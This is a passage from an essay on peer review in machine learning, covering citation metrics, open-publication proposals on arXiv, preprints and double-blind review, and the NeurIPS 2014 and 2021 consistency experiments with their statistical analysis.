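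Some published correlations are higher still because they compare department totals. Large departments produce more four-star papers and more highly cited papers than small ones, so the totals rise together even if the two measures are otherwise unrelated. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between the totals but only 0.39 between the shares of a department's papers in each category.

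It is also unclear how closely a second panel would have agreed with the first. Traag and Waltman had no repeat grades to compare, so they simulated them. If the grades contain a fair amount of chance, their simulations suggest that a second physics panel would have agreed with the first about as well as citations did. An Italian exercise had two reviewers for each paper, and *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) found that citation measures generally agreed with the reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. So the low correlations for single papers are partly due to inconsistent grading.

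A ministry dividing money among physics departments could reasonably use citation counts to avoid a lot of reading, because the counts look reliable when averaged over many papers. Finding important machine-learning research is harder because it means choosing individual papers, and averaging can't help with that.

### When citations and referees disagree

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Economists have tried to find out by studying what journal editors do with referees' advice. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched anonymised submissions at four leading economics journals to the citations the papers later received, whether or not those journals published them.

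Card and DellaVigna started from a simple model in which editors try to accept the best papers and citations measure quality without bias. If both assumptions hold, editors should weigh each clue about a paper by how well it predicts citations. They then relaxed the model to allow editors to set different standards for different authors, citations to differ systematically from quality, and publication in a good journal to increase citations by itself.

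The simple model mostly did well. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. But papers by prolific authors received more citations than other papers with the same recommendations and publication outcome. Editors also gave much more weight to prolific referees, although those referees predicted citations no better than the rest.

The extra weight editors give to prominent referees looks like a plain mistake, at least if the goal is to pick papers that will be cited. Papers by prominent authors get more citations than others with similar referee reports, and there are two possible explanations. Referees and editors may demand more of well-known authors, which would make their papers better than the reports suggest. Or the papers may be no better, and readers cite them more because they know the names. Citations and editors' decisions alone can't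 show how much of the difference in citations comes from quality and how much from fame.

*Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2020) found that papers by women received about 25% more citations than similar papers by men. If citations are a fair measure of quality, the journals were holding women to a higher standard. Editors mostly followed the referees, so women's papers were 6 percentage points less likely to be invited for revision than if editors had tried to maximise citations.

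Biased citations are a less likely explanation here, because economists have no obvious reason to cite women's papers more than they deserve. A survey reported in a 2018 draft by Card and colleagues also suggested that referees had held women's papers to a higher standard, and that readers were not citing them too generously. Citations therefore seem to have revealed a bias in refereeing in this case, though they may have introduced one in the case of prominent authors. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases using only citations and referees' reports, and the survey that helped to do so also relied on opinions.

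## The case for open publication on arXiv and blogs

Supporters of open publication expect most posted research to be unimportant, but they think a weak paper on a public archive does little harm because it takes up only a few minutes of a reader's time. A strong paper that a committee rejects may take years to reach the people who could use it, unless its authors have also posted it elsewhere. Citations take months to build up, but readers can run a paper's code or answer its argument within days.

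Sever (2023) makes the same case for biology in *Biomedical publishing*. He wants people to keep evaluating a paper after it appears, instead of deciding its merits once.

### LeCun's market for papers

Yann LeCun proposed a form of open publication for computer science in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*. He wanted science to progress as fast as possible, and thought selective conferences slowed it by favouring small improvements on established methods.

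LeCun's main example is SIFT, a method for recognising objects in photographs. Its inventor, David Lowe, sent early versions to two computer vision conferences in about 1997, and both rejected them. One of the two accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. Lowe decided the field wasn't interested and applied for a patent. The journal version came out in 2004 and was the most cited paper in engineering the following year. LeCun believes the delay held computer vision back by several years. But he also says that researchers took up SIFT only after Lowe showed them a working real-time system. If Lowe had posted the paper in 1997, people could have read it two years sooner, but they might have ignored it until that demonstration.

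LeCun's system would work like this:

1. Authors post a paper on an open repository when they judge it fit for the public. Anyone can cite it immediately, and each revision gets a version number.
2. Researchers form "reviewing entities". An entity could be one person, an informal group or something like a journal's board. It can review any paper at any time, whether or not the authors want it to, and several entities can rate the same paper.
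3. Authors can request a review, but from only one entity at a time. The entity has about two weeks to accept or refuse, and the paper stays online either way.
4. The entity publishes its reviews and can add a rating or a seal of approval. Reviewers may stay anonymous. Authors who revise a paper because of a review should cite that review.
5. Readers rate the reviews, which gives each reviewer a reputation score that LeCun calls "karma". Reviewers could also earn karma when papers they praised go on to succeed.

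LeCun compares this to a stock exchange, with papers as the securities and reviewing entities as the investors. An entity gains most by being the first to praise a good paper, so it has a reason to look for neglected ones. Conference reviewers have no such reason, because they read what the organisers assign them and get no credit for finding a good paper.

The weakness is how reviewers earn karma. If karma depends on which papers later succeed, a reviewer can earn it by praising everything from famous laboratories. An entity with a large following could also make its predictions come true, since its approval would bring a paper readers and citations.

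LeCun did not expect a flood of bad papers, because authors would gain nothing just by posting them. But arXiv's 2026 limits suggest that he was too optimistic.

ICLR tried part of the plan at its first meeting. ICLR's *Publication Model* for 2013 repeated much of LeCun's argument word for word. The meeting used the preprints, public reviews and signed comments that Lipton later described. Anyone could also ask the program chairs to make them an anonymous official reviewer. But one committee still chose the papers on a fixed date, so ICLR never tested the competition between reviewing entities.

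### Lorig's archive

Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, proposes a similar archive but relies on individual readers instead of LeCun's competing groups. Anyone with a verified scholarly identity could comment on papers and vote on both papers and comments, and votes would help decide what other readers see. People would normally sign their comments, but critics could use a permanent, verified pseudonym, because a junior researcher who publicly criticizes a senior one may later face that person on a hiring committee.

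He also borrows an idea from software, where programmers "fork" a project by copying its code and developing their own version. A reader could download a paper's source files, correct or extend them, and publish the result with an automatic link to the original. The links would show who had built on whose work, but not who had reinvented an idea without seeing the original.

Lorig is more candid than LeCun about whether people would take part. He cites a study of all the preprints posted in 2020 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main archives for biology and medicine, which found that only about 7% received a comment within roughly seven months. Most of the comments were criticisms and corrections like those referees make. To get more comments, Lorig proposes that universities count signed reviews as research output and that a small rotating group request a minimum number of reviews for every paper.

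That last measure would bring back some of the work that Lorig wants to save. He complains that referees spend most of their effort on papers that will never matter, yet every paper would again get reviewers whether or not it interested anyone. The system could still need fewer reviews, because nobody would have to review the same paper at the next conference. Two reviews each for 100 papers makes 200, compared with about 820 if authors send rejected papers to as many as four conferences.

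### How readers sort papers

In both designs, the first filter is the author's own caution. LeCun points out that a researcher risks little by sending an unfinished paper to an anonymous committee, whereas everyone can see the name on a preprint. But Tom Dietterich, one of arXiv's moderators, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2020) that even famous researchers' papers were still rough when they first appeared. He also described "flag-planting", in which authors hurry out a paper to claim an idea, so fear of losing credit to a rival can evidently outweigh fear of embarrassment. In one case, all the big laboratories posted papers on image captioning within a week of one another.

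Readers who download the code can test whether a method helps with their own problem. This works well for methods that run on public data with little compute, but badly when a result depends on a company's private data or on a training run that costs millions of dollars.

Other researchers also respond to openly published papers. LeCun considers it "practically certain" that any paper attracting interest will get a proper review, because researchers with competing methods want to expose its flaws and its supporters want to fix them. Dietterich recalled that when ICLR first used open review, a reader checked a paper's proofs without being asked, found a mistake and corrected it.

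Most people don't check papers themselves but rely on newsletters, reading groups or colleagues' recommendations. After ICLR met online in 2020, some researchers posted lists of their ten favourite papers on Twitter. Dietterich wished more researchers would do this, and imagined a network of people looking for good work by young researchers and obscure groups.

Finally, later papers build on an idea or drop it. This is the slowest filter, and it can fail if several papers cite an unchecked result and their readers treat it as established. LeCun assumes that readers will ignore bad papers, but they have to read some of a paper before they know it is bad. If 100 people each spend 20 minutes discovering that a draft isn't ready, that takes about 33 hours in total, probably more than three reviewers would have spent.

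### The ICLR 2018 defences

The best-documented success of open checking in machine learning concerns image recognition. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it. Many researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples.

Submissions to ICLR 2018 closed on 27 October 2017, and the committee announced its decisions on 29 January, according to ICLR's list of dates. It accepted 13 papers on defences. In February, before the conference opened on 30 April, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* on arXiv. They had tested the nine defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partly.

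An attacker usually searches for a harmful alteration by calculating the gradient, which shows how each small change to the picture affects the model's error. All seven defences made the gradient useless or misleading without making the model much harder to fool. Their authors had tried the usual attacks, seen them fail and concluded that the model was safe. The table gives four examples, each tested under different conditions.

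| Defence | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The team behind random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Another of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its authors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.

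Two of the nine defences held up, although the claims made for one were much weaker than those made for the other. The stronger defence was a method by Madry and colleagues that trains a model on adversarial examples. ICLR's committee had given that paper a poster and the detection method a talk. The outside test therefore corrected both the committee's ranking of the papers and its judgement of which were sound.

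Dietterich recalled that a group at Berkeley defeated all of the defences. That slightly overstates the result, but he was right about the speed. Outsiders exposed the flaw about three months after the submission deadline, and ICLR's reviewers had read the same papers without finding it.

Conditions were unusually good for this kind of check. A claim that a defence resists every attack of a certain size is easy to refute, because one successful attack is enough. Few machine-learning papers make claims like that. The subject was also fashionable, and the critics specialised in breaking defences. Four of the nine teams had released their complete code, which saved the critics some work.

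Conferences also gave the critics part of their reason to do the work. ICML accepted their paper and gave it a best-paper award. Adrian Colyer mentioned the award when he covered the paper that August on his blog of paper summaries, in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). If conferences stopped selecting papers altogether, critics would need some other reward.

### Influential work without prior review

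Some of the most widely used recent work in machine learning began as unreviewed posts and reports. Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers during training. Keller Jordan and others developed it in a public contest to train a language model to a set standard as fast as possible. They described it in a blog post, *Muon* (Jordan and colleagues, 2024). They claim that a model trained with it learns over 30% more from each example, and so needs at least 23% less data for the same result, while running time increases by under 3%.

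Contestants could see immediately whether a change to Muon helped. Such changes are part of the reason the record has fallen from 45 minutes to just over two. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post on the researcher Tri Dao's website, Muon is becoming the usual choice for training leading language models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

Understanding why Muon works has taken longer. Muon evens out the strength of each adjustment across different directions, and many researchers thought this explained its success. In May 2026, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) argued in *Muon is Not That Special* that random strengths, or strengths in reverse order, work just as well. Open publication had quickly established that the method was useful, but researchers still disagreed about why it worked well over a year later.

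The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its report on R1, a model trained to reason through problems, in January 2025. Other groups began trying to reproduce the results within days, and dozens of preprints had built on them before *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the report in September. Alibaba's report on its Qwen2.5 models has been on arXiv since December 2024, and thousands of papers cite it.

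These cases show that important work can spread without prior review, but not how much of it does. They are all successes, like the famous papers that critics of peer review pick from history, and nobody has counted the equally good blog posts that found no readers. DeepSeek and Alibaba also released models that people could download and try, so their reports had an advantage that a theorist's preprint lacks. Muon is better evidence, since readers had only a post and some code, but an optimizer is unusually easy to test because readers can time a training run, which they can't do for a new theory of why networks learn.

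### Preprints and anonymous review

Open posting conflicts with double-blind review, because a reviewer can find the authors' names by searching for the title. Researchers who favour posting early say that an idea can become outdated while its authors wait for one conference after another. Opponents object to the loss of anonymity and to the unfinished drafts that appear on arXiv in the days after each deadline.

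The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language research, tried a compromise by banning authors from posting or discussing a submission online from a month before the deadline until the end of the review. Figures from ICML 2021, which had no such rule, suggest that the ban would have hidden only some of the names. Rastogi and colleagues found that 1,934 of the 5,361 submissions were on arXiv before the review ended, and that authors had posted 1,016 of those more than a month before the deadline. Reviewers had come across these earlier preprints about as often as the later ones (8.6% compared with 8.1%). Rastogi and colleagues suggested that conferences could instead ask authors to submit under a different title with a reworded abstract.

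Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether posting a paper early helps it get accepted. They matched 1,486 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 that were posted before the review deadline with 1,486 similar submissions that were not, using 18 features such as topic, length and the authors' earlier citations. The early preprints had an acceptance rate about 10 percentage points higher. But they also received about twice as many citations over three years, so they may simply have been better papers.

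To allow for this, Elazar and colleagues used later citations as a stand-in for quality:

effect of posting early = gap in acceptance rate − gap in share of highly cited papers

Suppose the conference accepts 40% of early preprints and 30% of the matched papers, a gap of 10 points. If 31% of the early preprints and 24% of the matched papers become highly cited, that gap is 7 points. Subtracting it from the first gap leaves 3 points as the effect of posting. The actual estimates were below 4 points in seven of the nine versions the team tried, and four of the nine were not statistically significant.

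The method assumes that posting early does not itself increase a paper's citations over a fixed period from its first appearance. If it does, the subtraction removes too much. In the example, if posting had caused 3 of the 7 points, the real effect on acceptance would be 6 points rather than 3. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) found that papers posted before acceptance collected more citations, but it did not adjust for quality either, so we still don't know how much posting early raises a paper's citations.

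Elazar and colleagues also found no significant sign that early posting helped famous authors or institutions more than others. In one comparison, before the adjustment for quality, the gain was 2 points for the top ten institutions and 12 points for the rest, but the uncertainty was too large to call this a real difference. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), by contrast, found that among ICLR 2020 papers with similar review scores, those visible on arXiv did significantly better if they came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT or Cornell, but not if they came from other top-ten universities or from lower-ranked ones. That result is hard to interpret, because comparing enough groups of universities will turn up one that stands out by chance.

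These results, along with the small gaps that other researchers found at ICLR in 2026, suggest that preprints do some harm to anonymity but seldom determine whether a paper is accepted. ACL dropped its ban on early posting in January 2024. Elazar and colleagues would like a trial that randomly assigns authors to post early or wait, but it would need many volunteers.

### Papers that nobody notices

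Attention is a bigger problem for open publication. LeCun concedes that people may ignore papers by unknown authors, but replies that "at least they will be published". He thinks good ideas eventually get noticed, as he says they have on arXiv in physics and mathematics. Even if he is right, recognition may come too late to help a doctoral student find a job.

One of LeCun's own stories weakens his argument here. An author from a small country publishes a new idea in an obscure journal. Years later a prominent American reinvents it, and everybody cites the American. Someone eventually points out the earlier paper, but people go on citing the later one because everyone else does. The first paper was public all along and its author lacked readers, though LeCun blames the conference system. His remedy, letting people attach comments to the later paper, would help only if somebody had noticed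 the earlier one.

In the ICML survey, even specialists rarely came across a given preprint. Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers about papers that the conference had assigned to them partly because the subject matched their interests. Reviewers had already seen the preprint outside of reviewing only 8.4% of the time. About half of these preprints had been online for less than three months, so some would have gained more readers later. Still, a conference, unlike an archive, guarantees each submission about three readers.

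Lorig accepts that votes could increase the advantage of famous authors. He suggests hiding authors' names by default, giving less weight to votes that accumulate on popular papers, and directing readers to papers that few people have examined. Comments may also come more readily in a small field with a shared forum, such as AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. LeCun is right that most papers don't need a review, but when a paper gets no comments, we can't tell whether readers dismissed it or never opened it.

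### Readers outside the field

Silence is even harder for journalists and officials to interpret. In *Preprints Serve the Anti-science Agenda*, Green (2025) regards this as a reason to keep peer review, though he founded a journal and so has a stake in the question. In the AIhub discussion, the roboticist Sabine Hauert described a preprint in her field that was promoted in a press release but "really wasn't up to scratch" and was later nearly rejected in peer review.

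Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, arXiv received many papers on diagnosing the disease from chest X-rays. Dietterich said some reported accuracy to four significant figures after testing on only 100 images, though a test of that size can't measure accuracy more finely than one percentage point. The moderators rejected many of these papers, so even arXiv did some checking before publication where mistakes could affect patients.

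Lorig would keep such checks for subjects that affect public health or safety, label every paper with its review status and let readers flag problems quickly. He adds that peer review was never good at catching fraud, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats a journal's approval as proof. But a journalist who sees that a paper is labelled unreviewed still doesn't know whether to believe it, and she can't always wait for other researchers to respond. The critics of the ICLR defences were unusually quick and still took about three months, while a press release can reach newspapers on the day a preprint appears.

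## Would a second committee accept the same papers?

Readers can learn something about a paper from its acceptance only if other competent reviewers would probably have accepted it too. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 with what organisers call consistency experiments, sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees and comparing their decisions.

### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the trial they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two random groups, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Both committees reviewed all 170 papers, and the authors replied to each committee separately. The conference took any paper that either committee accepted. Four papers dropped out, leaving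 166.

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers (21 + 22), or 25.9%. On average, each accepted 26.2% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 38.7% of them (2 × 0.262 × 0.738).

This disagreement rate should have surprised few people, since before the results came out Cortes had guessed 25%, Lawrence had guessed 20%, and the median guess on a forecasting website was about 30%. But the rate looks fairly low mainly because the committees agreed on so many rejections, and people at a conference see only the accepted papers. The public reaction therefore centred on accept precision, the share of papers accepted by one committee that a second committee would also accept. Committee 2 accepted 22 of Committee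 1's 43 accepted papers (51%), and Committee 1 accepted 22 of Committee 2's 44 (50%). The committees did about twice as well as random selection, which would have given about 26%, but a second committee would still have changed about half of the programme.

The figure of one half is much less certain than the disagreement rate, because it is based on about 43 acceptances per committee rather than all 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true accept precision was between 38% and 64%. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were in the trial and may have judged them slightly more leniently.

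### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. The chairs that year, Beygelzimer and colleagues, ran a larger trial and hid it better. They duplicated each chosen paper in the reviewing system, assigned it two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people randomly between the two copies. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs. None of them knew about the trial. Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors about it just before releasing the reviews, and asked them to keep it secret and answer each set of reviews independently.

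The trial covered 882 papers, but authors withdrew 118 of them after seeing the first reviews. The table shows what happened to the other 764.

| | Copy: talk or spotlight | Copy: poster | Copy: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: talk or spotlight | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Original: poster | 9 | 74 | 94 |
| Original: rejected | 13 | 83 | 462 |

Both committees accepted 99 of the 882 papers, and exactly one committee accepted another 203. The committees therefore disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% that Beygelzimer and colleagues would have expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Accept precision, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted, was 49.4%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) puts the margin of error for accept precision at roughly 43% to 55%, much narrower than in 2014.

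The 23.0% counts each withdrawn paper as an agreement, although neither committee reached a decision on it. Huang leaves these papers out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6% (203 of 764). The acceptance rate among the remaining papers was 26.2%, the same as in 2014. The committees disagreed about 25.9% of papers that year, so fivefold growth had apparently not made the decisions better or worse.

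For 50 papers, authors ignored the instruction to treat both sets of reviews equally and replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. This could have created disagreements that had nothing to do with the reviewers, but the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so the one-sided replies can't explain many of the 203 disagreements.

### How much of a score is personal opinion

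Cortes and Lawrence trace the disagreement to reviewers' personal opinions. Their model divides each score, on a scale of 1 to 10, into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer's offset + personal opinion

Shared quality is what all the reviewers of a paper see in it. The offset is how generous a reviewer is across all papers, and personal opinion is one reviewer's reaction to one paper. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores and estimated variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for personal opinion.

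Conference chairs can estimate an offset and subtract it, because a harsh reviewer is harsh on several papers. About half of the remaining variation is shared and half is personal, so two single reviews of the same paper should correlate at

1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

Averaging three independent reviews divides the variance of the personal part by three. The average scores of two committees should therefore correlate at

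1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3) = 0.75

The observed correlation between the two committees' average scores in 2014 was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence call this consistent with the predicted 0.50, but that prediction is for single reviews, and each committee's average combined about three. The correct prediction for such averages is about three standard errors above the observed correlation, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

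If the averages of three reviews correlate at 0.55 between committees, single reviews from different committees correlate at only about 0.29. Huang does the same calculation for 2021, when the averages correlated at 0.586, and gets 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers or 0.32 if it had three. By this measure, personal opinion and other chance factors account for about 70% of the variation in scores rather than half.

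The most likely reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same paper adjust their scores after discussing it, so their scores are no longer independent. If the model uses the adjusted scores, it treats their agreement as a sign of the paper's quality, but a second committee has its own discussion and may settle on different scores. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion in 2025. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 over the same stage. These are different conferences, but the comparison suggests that discussion mostly increases agreement within a committee.

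Discussion can increase agreement between committees. In 2018 Hannah Bast had two committees of 12 people review all 51 papers submitted to one track of ESA, a European conference on algorithms. She reports in Communications of the ACM's *PART 1* that the similarity between the committees' rankings of the serious candidates rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after reviewers discussed each paper, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Further debate about the remaining papers didn't increase agreement. Bast constantly reminded members to reply to one another, which chairs of a conference with thousands of reviewers can hardly do.

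Other explanations for the gap in 2014 seem weaker. An area chair may recruit reviewers with similar tastes, who would agree with one another more than with other reviewers. The chairs may also have removed the offsets imperfectly, but even leaving them in would lower the predicted correlation only to 0.72.

Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and scores that were half subjective, and found an accept precision of about 63%. If instead two committees' average scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.55, and each committee accepts its top quarter of papers, accept precision is about 51%, almost exactly the actual result.

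### Why a stricter conference is more arbitrary

Two committees share a smaller fraction of their choices when they accept fewer papers. A paper at the top of one committee's list usually got there through both merit and lucky reviewers, and that luck doesn't carry over to a second committee. The stricter the conference, the more luck a paper needs. At the same correlation of 0.55, committees that accept their top half share about 69% of their choices, while those that accept their top tenth share only about 36%.

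Beygelzimer and colleagues could check this because area chairs had marked some posters as papers they wouldn't mind rejecting, and some rejections as papers they wouldn't mind accepting. The researchers used these marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| What counts as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accept precision | Improvement on chance |
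|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 11% | 8% |
| All except posters the area chair would give up | 16.0% | 37% | 25% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 49% | 35% |
| Actual acceptances plus rejections the area chair would reverse | 34.4% | 57% | 35% |

The last column shows how much less often the committees disagreed about accepted papers than they would have if they had chosen at random. Choosing at random, at the actual acceptance rate, each committee would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees rejected 50.6%, which is 35% less.

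The two committees agreed least on which papers should be talks and spotlights. One chose 29 and the other 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. That overlap is even smaller than the scores alone would suggest, perhaps because the organisers also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience. Readers who use spotlights to decide what to read first are therefore relying on the decision that was least repeatable between the committees.

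Accepting more papers raises accept precision, but some of the increase is automatic, since a conference that accepted everything would have an accept precision of 100%. The improvement on chance was no greater at an acceptance rate of 34.4% than at 22.7%. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a much stricter NeurIPS would be more arbitrary, while a more lenient one might not be much less arbitrary.

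### Chance, or papers that could go either way

Many people say these experiments show that chance decides half of the programme. The totals also fit a bleaker model, in which some papers have no hope and a coin toss decides each of the others, so no paper is sure to be accepted. Two committees with separate coins would disagree about half of the coin-toss papers and both accept a quarter of them. The 43 disagreements in 2014 would then imply 86 coin-toss papers, of which both committees would accept 21 or 22. They accepted 22. For 2021, when there were 203 disagreements, the model predicts 101 or 102 shared acceptances, and there were 99.

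A model more favourable to peer review, in which papers differ by degrees and the better ones have better odds, as in the bell-curve calculation, fits the totals about as well. But the two models make different predictions about a committee's favourite papers. With bell curves, a paper that one committee ranks in its top 3% should have roughly a three-in-four chance of acceptance by the other. In the 2021 table, committees chose papers for talks or spotlights 54 times, and the other committee rejected the paper in 26 of those cases, or 48%. It rejected ordinary posters 51% of the time. A committee's choice of a paper for a talk or spotlight rather than a poster was therefore almost no guide to whether the other committee would accept it, although 54 choices is a small sample and the organisers didn't make them on scores alone.

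ESA's two committees also disagreed about which papers were best. Of nine papers that looked like clear acceptances to one committee, the other rejected four. They agreed much more about the weakest papers, and neither committee considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected. In *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, Bast (2019) puts the overlap between the accepted papers at 58% to 70%, depending on whether each committee took its top 12, 11 or 10.

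Defenders of the committees reply that many papers are borderline, so a conference could fairly accept or reject them. In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal found that 775 of 1,419 submissions to ICLR 2019 received only middling scores, from 4 to 7, and that the conference accepted 32% of those. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when they did not count disagreements where the area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way.

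They also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, respondents said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But only 99 of the 203 papers received any answer, and only 18 received answers from both committees.

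The allowance for borderline papers is generous. Ignoring some disagreements would make even random decisions look more consistent, so it isn't fair to compare 16.0% with the original 35.1%. There were also strong disagreements, including 24 cases in which each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

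The two interpretations are more compatible than they sound. A committee that rejects a borderline paper hasn't made a mistake, which is a good defence against the charge that reviewers are careless. But luck with reviewers still decides whether the paper's authors can list a conference acceptance on their CVs. An employer who sees the acceptance can infer that the paper probably wasn't hopeless, but has little reason to rank it above a borderline paper that the conference rejected.

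### Since 2021

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, so the 2021 trial remains the latest direct measurement in machine learning. In October 2026 Huang listed the two NeurIPS trials as the only ones. The 2021 trial added about 10% to the committee's work, but Bast argues that the added work is negligible if different conferences take turns running the experiment.

Recent experiments have tested AI use in reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML randomly assigned reviewers to a rule banning language models or one allowing limited help from them, and that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. NeurIPS designed its 2026 trial to compare reviews written with and without a language model's help. Neither trial shows how often a second committee would reverse a decision.

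The 2021 figures may be out of date. In 2025 the chairs of NeurIPS had to recruit more first-time area chairs and rely less on reviewers' bids, because some people had been colluding to review one another's papers. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then criticising the paper or staying silent in the private discussion.

Two studies have simulated second committees using ICLR's public scores. Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers with a final decision in most years from 2017 to 2025, and finds no reliable upward trend in disagreement. But the method probably underestimates disagreement. When checked against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the true figure was 26.6%.

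Arbuzov and colleagues used the scores reviewers gave before any discussion and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, which accepts the top 32% of papers, a rerun with new reviewers would keep 56% of the accepted papers from ICLR 2023 but only 47% from ICLR 2027, whose first reviews came out in the autumn of 2026. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023, but the scores of different papers had moved closer together. With fewer clear acceptances and more papers near the cut-off, an ordinary difference of opinion changed more decisions.

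The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores up to 2025. First impressions have probably become less useful for telling papers apart, but it isn't clear that final decisions had become less repeatable by 2025.

### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

Conferences could easily make their committees agree, but agreement wouldn't show that the decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would always make the same choices, but not the correct ones. If committees disagree about a paper, however, at least one of them must be wrong, assuming there is a right answer.

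This matters more now that software can write reviews. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who built the system that rewrites papers to attract more citations, found that committees of language models agreed with each other more than the human committees at NeurIPS did. But models with similar training could share blind spots and so agree on the same mistakes.

Reviewers can agree more and still choose worse papers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated discussions in which reviewers moved their scores towards one another, as real reviewers at ICLR had done, but learned nothing new about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7% for 2025. A paper belonged there if it would rank that high once enough reviewers had scored it, so the simulation didn't measure biases that all reviewers share. It also left out the chance that a real discussion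 corrects a misunderstanding.

Lawrence goes further in his slides, *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, concluding that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If every committee rejected a certain kind of unusual paper, such papers would never get in, but if committees are inconsistent, authors can try again elsewhere. This is a good argument against forcing reviewers to agree.

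Comparing the committees' decisions can't show whether they chose the right papers. Answering that required evidence from outside the review process, so seven years after the conference Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the papers.

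## Do review scores predict which papers become influential?

By 2021, the accepted papers that NeurIPS reviewers had scored highest in 2014 had hardly more citations than the rest. Cortes and Lawrence looked up all 414 accepted papers on Semantic Scholar and put their citation counts on a logarithmic scale:

citation impact = log₁₀(1 + number of citations)

The correlation between a paper's citation impact and its average review score was 0.05, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

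Reviewers had also given each paper an impact score and rated their confidence in their own review. The impact score was 2 if the work might have a major impact on part of the field and 1 if it was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". Cortes and Lawrence compared both ratings with citations, then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, including 177 that had appeared only on arXiv.

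| Papers | Reviewers' rating | Correlation with citation impact | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Review score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Impact score | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 680 rejected | Review score | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Among accepted papers, the confidence rating is the best predictor of citation impact. It is associated with about 6% of the variation in impact, as measured by the squared correlation.

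Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their opinion of the paper did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. The two committees' confidence in their reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.39, so confidence depends partly on the paper. But reviewers may also be more confident in popular areas, where papers get more citations anyway.

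Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Part of this difference is a statistical effect.

### Restriction of range

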